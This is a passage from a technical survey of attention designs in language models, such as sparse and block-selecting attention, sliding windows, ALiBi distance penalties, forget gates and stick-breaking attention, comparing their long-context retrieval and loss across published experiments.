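The zeros brought no clear gain in quality. A model with 340 million parameters averaged 48.0% accuracy on eight benchmarks with Elastic-Softmax and 48.4% when ordinary softmax replaced it. Elastic-Softmax mainly changed where the attention weight went. In a separate comparison, the first token's share fell from 5.5% to 0.2%. Fu and colleagues report a sparsity of 59.58%, which by their definitions is the share of attention weight that no longer goes to any position, rather than the share of positions with zero weight.

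GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead handles underload by adding a learned bias to the softmax denominator. Fu and colleagues describe this bias as a virtual sink token. It absorbs unneeded weight without setting any other weight to zero.

### Reading only part of the input

Entmax has to compute every score before it can determine which weights are zero. With causal masking, an input of 128,000 tokens requires about 8.2 billion comparisons per head and layer. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that this computation, which grows quadratically with input length, can account for most of the compute needed to run a model at such lengths. Designs that never read most positions are mainly meant to reduce this computation.

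The simplest selection rule is top-$k$ attention, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and applies softmax to them alone. This bounds dispersion: with $k = 32$ and a lead of 4, a match keeps at least about 64% of the weight at any length, while under ordinary softmax it could fall to 0.08% at 65,536 positions. But a simple implementation still computes every score before discarding most of them, and the discarded positions get no gradient.

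Bounded dispersion didn't make top-$k$ models generalise to longer sequences on the recall task. In tests by Vasylenko and colleagues, a model with $k = 32$ was almost perfect at 256 tokens but scored 46% at 512 and 6% at 1,024. Softmax still scored 99.5% at 1,024. Top-$k$ did better than softmax at reversing sequences, scoring 57% at 256 tokens compared with 0% for softmax.

Block selection also reduces the number of comparisons. The model divides the input into blocks, represents each block by a short summary, and compares the query with the summaries. It then reads individual tokens only in the blocks that score highest. Suppose each block has 64 tokens, and each query reads 32 blocks plus a window of the latest 512 tokens. With an input of 131,072 tokens, a query needs 2,048 comparisons with summaries, 2,048 with tokens in the chosen blocks and 512 with tokens in the window. The total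 is 4,608, about 28 times fewer than full attention needs. The number of summaries still grows with the input, so the total computation remains quadratic, although much smaller. The model must also keep the keys and values of unread blocks in memory, because a later query may need them.

Selecting which positions to compare also takes computation. The Routing Transformer groups positions by content and compares only positions in the same group. Singh points out that this grouping can make it slower than full attention at moderate sequence lengths.

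A block's summary can also hide the one token that matters. Suppose the summary is the average of the block's keys, so that the block's score is the average of its tokens' scores. A block with one match that scores 4 and 63 tokens that score 0 gets about 0.06, so it ranks below a block in which every token scores 0.1. A head that read every token would give the match the largest weight.

Native Sparse Attention, a 2025 design from DeepSeek and collaborators, compresses each block of tokens into a summary and selects a fixed number of blocks. Learned gates then combine the results of attention to the summaries, to the tokens in the selected blocks, and to a local window. The model is trained with this selection in place, rather than having it added afterwards for speed.

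### Equally steady attention, very different retrieval

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steady attention is enough to find a fact in a long text. It compared Native Sparse Attention with full softmax attention and two other block designs, HiLS and DashAttention. HiLS adds a landmark token after every 63 tokens and uses the landmarks to choose up to 32 blocks, which it weights by their retrieval scores. DashAttention applies entmax to the block scores, so the number of blocks it reads can vary.

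Each model had 345 million parameters and was trained on about 30 billion tokens, in texts of 8,000 tokens. All four used HoPE, a version of rotary encoding without the slowest rotations, which may reach unfamiliar angles on longer inputs. Hu and colleagues measured how often each model found a single planted fact, or "needle", how much attention entropy changed, and how often the block with the needle ranked first in at least one layer and group of heads.

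| Attention | Needle found, 8K | Needle found, 128K | Entropy change, 8K to 64K | Needed block ranked first, 8K | Needed block ranked first, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 100% | 0% | 2.64 | – | – |
| DashAttention | 85% | 0% | 1.38 | 38% | 1% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 89% | 9% | 0.31 | 29% | 10% |
| HiLS | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 97% | 98% |

As the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, full attention spread out as expected. Its average entropy rose from 4.44 to 7.07, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 85 positions to one over about 1,200. Entropy changed little in Native Sparse Attention and HiLS because both read a fixed number of blocks. Yet at 128,000 tokens, HiLS always found the needle and Native Sparse Attention almost never did.

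Entropy measures how concentrated the attention weight is, but not whether it falls on the relevant positions. The model reads a fixed number of blocks, so it covers a smaller share of the text as the input grows. With blocks of 64 positions, reading 32 of them covers a quarter of an 8,000-token text but only 1.6% of a 128,000-token one. In Native Sparse Attention, the needed block was among the top eight in 84% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 34% at 64,000. For HiLS, the figures were 97% and 98%. If no head reads the needed block, sharpening the weights on the other blocks can't recover its contents.

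A model can also read the right block and still answer incorrectly. Hu and colleagues also trained HiLS without any positional encoding and tested it on texts that contained several similar facts, two of which it had to retrieve. At 32,000 tokens, the needed blocks were in the top eight 97.5% of the time but ranked first only 39% of the time, and the model answered correctly 16% of the time. Because HiLS weights blocks by their retrieval scores, a needed block with a low rank contributes little to the output.

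This model also got worse at long texts as training continued. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, its average accuracy on three retrieval tasks rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. Over the same period, a small network could read each token's absolute position more accurately from the model's internal vectors. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to positions within the training length. A model that selects blocks therefore still needs a suitable positional encoding, and the choice of encoding affected both the ranking of blocks and the entropy.

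Dispersion caused much of full attention's difficulty. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of position raised its accuracy on the single needle from 0% to 98% without retraining, even though the factor reaches only 1.28 at 128,000 tokens. The scores must already have favoured the right position, but by too little. With several similar facts, the same change raised accuracy from 0% to 48%, compared with 88% for HiLS. On tracking chains of variables, full attention with this change reached 6%, compared with 69% for HiLS.

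The comparison has limits. Three of the four researchers also helped design HiLS. Native Sparse Attention was already behind at 8,000 tokens, where it ranked the needed block first only 29% of the time, so it may have needed a larger model or more training to learn good summaries. The researchers also turned 5% of the training examples into retrieval tasks like those in the test. They measured rankings only up to 64,000 tokens, so the explanation for the gap at 128,000 assumes that the trend continues. Still, two models with almost equally steady attention gave opposite results, so steady attention doesn't guarantee retrieval.

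The single-needle test also has only one right block. If the text assigns x a new value in each of 300 blocks, all 300 match a query about x, and a model that reads only 32 of them may miss the current value. Even if it reads the right block, it can blend the current value with 31 old ones. The model can return the latest value reliably only if the block scores and the token scores within blocks both favour later assignments.

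## Local attention: windows and distance penalties in language models

Local attention restricts a head to positions near the query, or biases it toward them, whatever they contain. Block selection, by contrast, compares contents to choose which positions a head reads. Several large models from 2025 and 2026 use local attention in most of their layers, mainly to save memory and computation.

### Windows, penalties and forget gates

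A sliding window lets each position attend only to itself and the $W - 1$ positions before it. It hides older positions the same way causal masking hides later ones, and softmax works as usual inside the window.

ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, keeps all earlier positions visible but subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\big(s_{ij} - m\,(i-j)\big)$$

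Press, Smith and Lewis introduced this penalty in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) as a replacement for positional encodings. Each head has its own slope $m$, which stays fixed during training. In a layer with $H$ heads, head $h$ has the slope $2^{-8h/H}$, so eight heads have slopes of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes, but those models didn't do well on longer inputs.

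A forget gate makes the penalty depend on the text. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, compute a number $f_l$ between 0 and 1 from the vector $x_l$ at each position, and add the logarithms of all the gates that come after the key:

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\Big(s_{ij} + \sum_{l=j+1}^{i} \log f_l\Big), \qquad f_l = \sigma(w \cdot x_l + b)$$

A gate of 1 doesn't change how much earlier positions count, while a gate of 0.05 makes them count one twentieth as much. If every gate equals $e^{-m}$, the formula becomes ALiBi.

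### A distant match and a nearby distraction

The table applies these rules to "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2". Matches score 4 and other positions score 0, except in the last row, which repeats the earlier stick-breaking results. The forget gates are 0.05 at each assignment to x and 1 elsewhere.

| Rule | x? (answer 2) | y? (answer 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over everything | 3.34 | 6.71 |
| Window, latest two assignments | 1.98 | 1.50 |
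| Window, latest four assignments | 3.51 | 6.77 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/2 | 2.82 | 6.31 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 3.34 | 6.71 |
| Forget gates at x | 2.14 | 2.63 |
| Stick-breaking | 2.14 | 6.42 |

No window length produces both correct answers. A window long enough to include y=7 also includes x=5, so softmax blends x=5 with x=2. ALiBi's steepest slope gives a match only 1.65 times the weight of an equally good match one step farther back, so it doesn't single out the latest x either.

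A forget gate belongs to a position and applies to every later query, so a head that forgets at each assignment to x can find the latest x but also forgets the y before it. In stick-breaking attention, x=2 blocks older positions only for queries that match x. A model with forget gates could use different heads for different variables, but it has a limited number of heads.

The differences grow when the only match is far away. Suppose it is 100 positions back and the 99 closer positions are all non-matches. The scores are those from the earlier table on leakage, where matches have a match probability of 0.95 and non-matches 0.001.

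| Rule | Weight on the match |
|---|---|
| Softmax over everything | 0.99 |
| Window of 64 | 0 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/2 | under $10^{-17}$ |
| ALiBi, slope 1/16 | 0.70 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 0.99 |
| Stick-breaking | 0.86 |

The window and the steep ALiBi head instead return an average of nearby tokens that have nothing to do with the query.

A single irrelevant token can cause the same error. If a match's attention score is 4 higher than the irrelevant token's before the distance penalty, ALiBi still gives the irrelevant token more weight once it is more than $4/m$ steps closer to the query, which is 8 steps for a slope $m$ of 1/2 and 1,024 steps for 1/256. In stick-breaking attention, an irrelevant token next to the query gets a weight equal only to its own match probability, however far back the match is.

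### Steep slopes turn heads into windows

In practice, ALiBi heads with steep slopes attend only to a window of nearby tokens. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, point out that once the penalty reaches roughly 90, the exponential is too small for the computer's number format and rounds to zero. In a layer with 16 heads, this happens after 124 tokens for the steepest slope and after 22,358 for the flattest. For a query at position 2,048, an average of about 36% of each head's weights round to zero.

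The rounding does little harm because the lost weights were already negligible. When Schröder and colleagues capped the penalty to prevent the rounding, their models performed about the same. But the software still computes a score for every token whose weight rounds to zero. For a head that can reach 124 tokens in a 2,048-token text, 88% of this work is wasted, and an explicit window could skip it.

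A model also has to train with the penalty to benefit from it. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, used small language models to predict how long people take to read each word. Adding ALiBi to an already trained model made the predictions worse, but training with ALiBi made them better than those of a model with no recency bias. Clark and colleagues suggest that the mixture of slopes lets different heads track different grammatical links.

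### Why models mix local and global layers

When a model generates text, it keeps in memory the keys and values of all the positions it may still need. A layer with a window has to keep only those of the latest $W$ positions, however long the text is, while a global layer has to keep them all because it reads the whole text.

| Model | Local layers | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5 of every 6 | 1,024 |
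| Olmo 3 | 3 of every 4 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 of 60 | 1,024 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3 of every 4 | 2,048 |

Based on the description in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), the layers of Gemma 4 31B hold about 1.4 million positions in total at a context length of 131,072 tokens. If all 60 layers were global, they would hold 7.9 million. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), stored keys and values caused a memory overhead of 60% in a two-billion-parameter model with only global layers. With three local layers for each global one and a window of 1,024 tokens, the overhead was under 15%. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly uses windows to allow training on longer texts and to keep the resources needed to run the model manageable. The model's last layer is always global.

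Windows barely affect how well these models predict text. The Gemma team found that perplexity changed little even with seven local layers for each global one, and that they could shorten the windows considerably without making it worse.

Retrieval is much more sensitive. *INTRA* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on finding planted facts, with attention always local in 28 of its 32 layers. The model scored 0.028 out of 1 when the other four layers also used local attention, 0.923 when they used a form of block-sparse attention that can reach distant text, and 1.000 when they used full attention.

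Stacking local layers should extend their reach, because each layer can pass information from one window to the next. With windows of 4,096 tokens, 32 layers could in principle relay a fact across about 131,000 tokens. But when every layer in the *INTRA* experiment had such a window, the model scored 1.000 on texts of 4,000 tokens and only 0.111 on texts of 32,000. The last window covers one eighth of a 32,000-token text, so the model scored close to what it would get by finding only the facts in that window. The layers seem to have passed on almost nothing from earlier windows, at least after the amount of training in this experiment.

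Global layers can also handle position differently from local ones. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that uses rotary encoding only in its local layers, where attention reaches no further than 2,048 tokens. Its global layers have no position encoding and rely on order information from the local layers. The aim is to let the model handle longer inputs, since the rotary encoding never has to cover an unfamiliar distance.

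Global attention can also be combined with methods other than windows that take less computation. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three layers of gated DeltaNet, the linear attention with a fixed-size memory, for each layer of full attention. *LoGo* (2026) chooses between local and global attention separately for each token instead of for a whole layer. On the 32,000-token version of RULER, the long-context benchmark, this did better than mixing whole layers with the same share of global attention.

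### Stick-breaking attention in full language models

Tan and colleagues provide the main evidence on how a preference for the closest match works in ordinary language models. In their first experiment, they trained models with about 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, then measured the loss on Wikipedia text with contexts of 2,048 to 64,000 tokens. The paper gives the training length as 2,048 tokens in most places and 1,024 in one.

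Only the stick-breaking model's loss kept falling as the context grew, and it was lower than every other method's. Softmax attention without positional encoding got worse with longer contexts, contrary to Kazemnejad and colleagues' results on small algorithmic tasks. Rotary encoding by itself also failed. Rescaling its frequencies gave the best result among the positional encodings, but the loss still rose. ALiBi did better than FIRE, which learns its distance penalty.

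Hu and colleagues show how much rotary encoding depends on such rescaling. Their softmax model, trained on 8,000 tokens, found every planted fact at that length and none at 16,000. After they rescaled the frequencies and sharpened the attention without retraining the model, it found 99% of them at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000.

Since ALiBi acts like a soft window, Tan and colleagues also tested real windows. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the loss fell until the context reached about 8,000 tokens and then stayed level. With a window of 2,048, the loss rose slightly. That window was as long as the training texts, so no tokens had fallen outside it during training. A window of 512 did worst, but all three avoided the sharp increases in loss of the other softmax models.

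Tan and colleagues then trained larger models on a trillion tokens, with texts of 4,096 tokens. The softmax versions used rotary encoding. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. "Examples" are solved questions in the prompt.

| Test | 1B, softmax | 1B, stick-breaking | 3B, softmax | 3B, stick-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
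| Average of eight benchmarks | 58.8 | 59.5 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 13.8 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| MMLU, no examples | 25.7 | 28.4 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| MMLU, five examples | 25.2 | 29.3 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K, five examples | – | – | 44.1 | 42.3 |
| GSM8K, eight examples with reasoning | – | – | 44.2 | 49.7 |

Tan and colleagues expected stick-breaking attention to do better when the prompt contains examples, because earlier examples would distract it less from the current question. The one-billion-parameter models fit this, although both were close to guessing on MMLU. But with three billion parameters, stick-breaking attention led by 4.7 points without examples and by 3.8 with five, so something other than resistance to distraction must account for most of that lead. The GSM8K results point in opposite directions, and the tables don't show how much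 scores vary between training runs, so the small differences may be partly due to chance.

The retrieval results are clearer. On RULER, the one-billion-parameter stick-breaking model had a higher average score than the softmax model with rescaled rotary encoding. It still found planted facts well in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, while the softmax model's accuracy dropped significantly. Vasylenko and colleagues' stick-breaking models had failed at 16,384 tokens, but those models had only four layers and were trained on sequences of at most 64 tokens.

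Further training on 16,000-token texts also helped the stick-breaking model more than the softmax model. The stick-breaking model's loss kept improving at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, while the softmax model improved only slightly and still had trouble at those lengths.

The largest comparison used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, so only some of the parameters are active for any given token.

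| Total parameters (active) | Training tokens | Attention | Average of eight tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 billion (1 billion) | 2 trillion | Softmax | 58.6 | 55.5 | 50.8 |
| 6.5 billion (1 billion) | 2 trillion | Stick-breaking | 60.4 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| 28.6 billion (6 billion) | 3 trillion | Softmax | 68.6 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
| 28.6 billion (6 billion) | 3 trillion | Stick-breaking | 69.6 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

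The advantage persists at this scale, but these stick-breaking models also had the learned vector for leftover weight and a normalisation step for each head. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, these additions made little difference, and stick-breaking attention without them beat softmax by 1.7 points on average. If the same holds for larger models, most of the gain comes from the attention rule. However, stick-breaking attention is slower to train.

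### What a low loss on long texts shows

A model can have a low average loss on a long text while using only a small part of it for each prediction. Suppose a model reads only the most recent 1,000 tokens, and its loss is 3 for each of the first 1,000 tokens of a text and 2 for each token after that. Its average loss is 2.49 on a text of 2,048 tokens and 2.02 on one of 65,536. The average falls with length because the poorly predicted opening makes up a smaller share of a longer text.

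Press and colleagues found this effect in their own results. An ALiBi model trained on 512-token sequences had a perplexity of 19.73 when they tested it on separate pieces of 512 tokens, and 18.40 on pieces of 3,072. When they repeated the test with as much earlier text for every prediction as the length allowed, perplexity was 17.98 at 512 tokens and 18.30 at 3,072. Because longer inputs no longer helped, they concluded that the model might not be using text beyond its training length at all.

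ALiBi still prevented a breakdown on inputs longer than the training sequences. Press and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters each on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on sequences of 2,048. Perplexity was 8.92 with ALiBi and 48.85 with sine and cosine encodings. A stable loss is useful for running a model on long inputs, but it doesn't show that the model can find a fact in them.

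Tan and colleagues report one average for each context length, so some of the decline in the stick-breaking model's loss may have the same cause. That cause can't explain the model's lead over the others, because they were tested on the same lengths and their losses levelled off or rose. The RULER results are better evidence that the stick-breaking model can use distant text.

Lin and colleagues instead measured the loss separately at each position in the text. A loss that keeps falling at later positions shows that the model benefits from the additional context. They trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens. The loss fell throughout this length in the models with forget gates and those with ordinary softmax attention, but it stopped falling after about 10,000 tokens in three recurrent models. In the retrieval test, the models with forget gates also found planted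 facts almost perfectly within the training length, while the recurrent ones did poorly.

### Where favouring recent text hurts

Some tasks need this bias toward nearby tokens. In a task from Vasylenko and colleagues, the model must count within the current cluster of tokens and ignore earlier clusters. Softmax attention with ALiBi was 100% accurate at every length up to 4,096 tokens, but accuracy fell to 17% with rotary encoding.

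Retrieval tasks need a wider range of distances. Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and varied only the position encoding. In the passkey test, the text begins with a phrase that the model must repeat after a stretch of filler. In the needle test, the phrase is inside a real document. Each score is the average accuracy over different distances, either up to 2,048 tokens ("within") or from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens ("beyond"), and the maximum is 1.

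| Position method | Passkey, within | Passkey, beyond | Needle, within | Needle, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi, standard slopes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| ALiBi, only steep slopes | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| ALiBi, only flat slopes | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic penalty, adjusted slopes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Rotary | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Using only steep slopes lowered scores on the needle test, as expected from heads that can't attend beyond 512 tokens. These models still found some needles farther away, which suggests that their layers relayed some information. Using only flat slopes lowered scores just as much, so retrieval seems to need both local and far-reaching heads. Even the standard slopes did better than rotary encoding. Schröder and colleagues suspect that small models with little training benefit most from a preference for recent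 text, so this ranking may not hold for large models.

The best variants replace distance with its logarithm, which changes the penalty from $m\,d$ to $m \log(d+1)$. The weight then falls as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. At 4,000 tokens, ALiBi's flattest head reduces a position's weight by a factor of about six million, while the flattest logarithmic head reduces it by a factor of about 4,800. A distant match with a high score can therefore overcome the logarithmic penalty much more easily. But the gains beyond the training length varied a lot between runs.

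All of these remedies scored within about one point of ordinary ALiBi on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the difference between 0.13 and 0.67 on the needle test.

Penalties that depend on content do less damage, but they may still do some. Lin and colleagues found that models with forget gates matched ordinary transformers overall on 14 long-text tasks. One exception was completing code using other files from the same project, where two designs scored 9.1 and 8.1 with the gates and 14.3 and 14.1 without them. The cause is unclear. Forgetting could explain the gap, since the relevant file may be far back, but two of the recurrent models, which also forget, scored 15.2 and 16.6 on the same task. The gates' advantage in loss shrank as models got larger, perhaps because larger models handle long texts better without forgetting.
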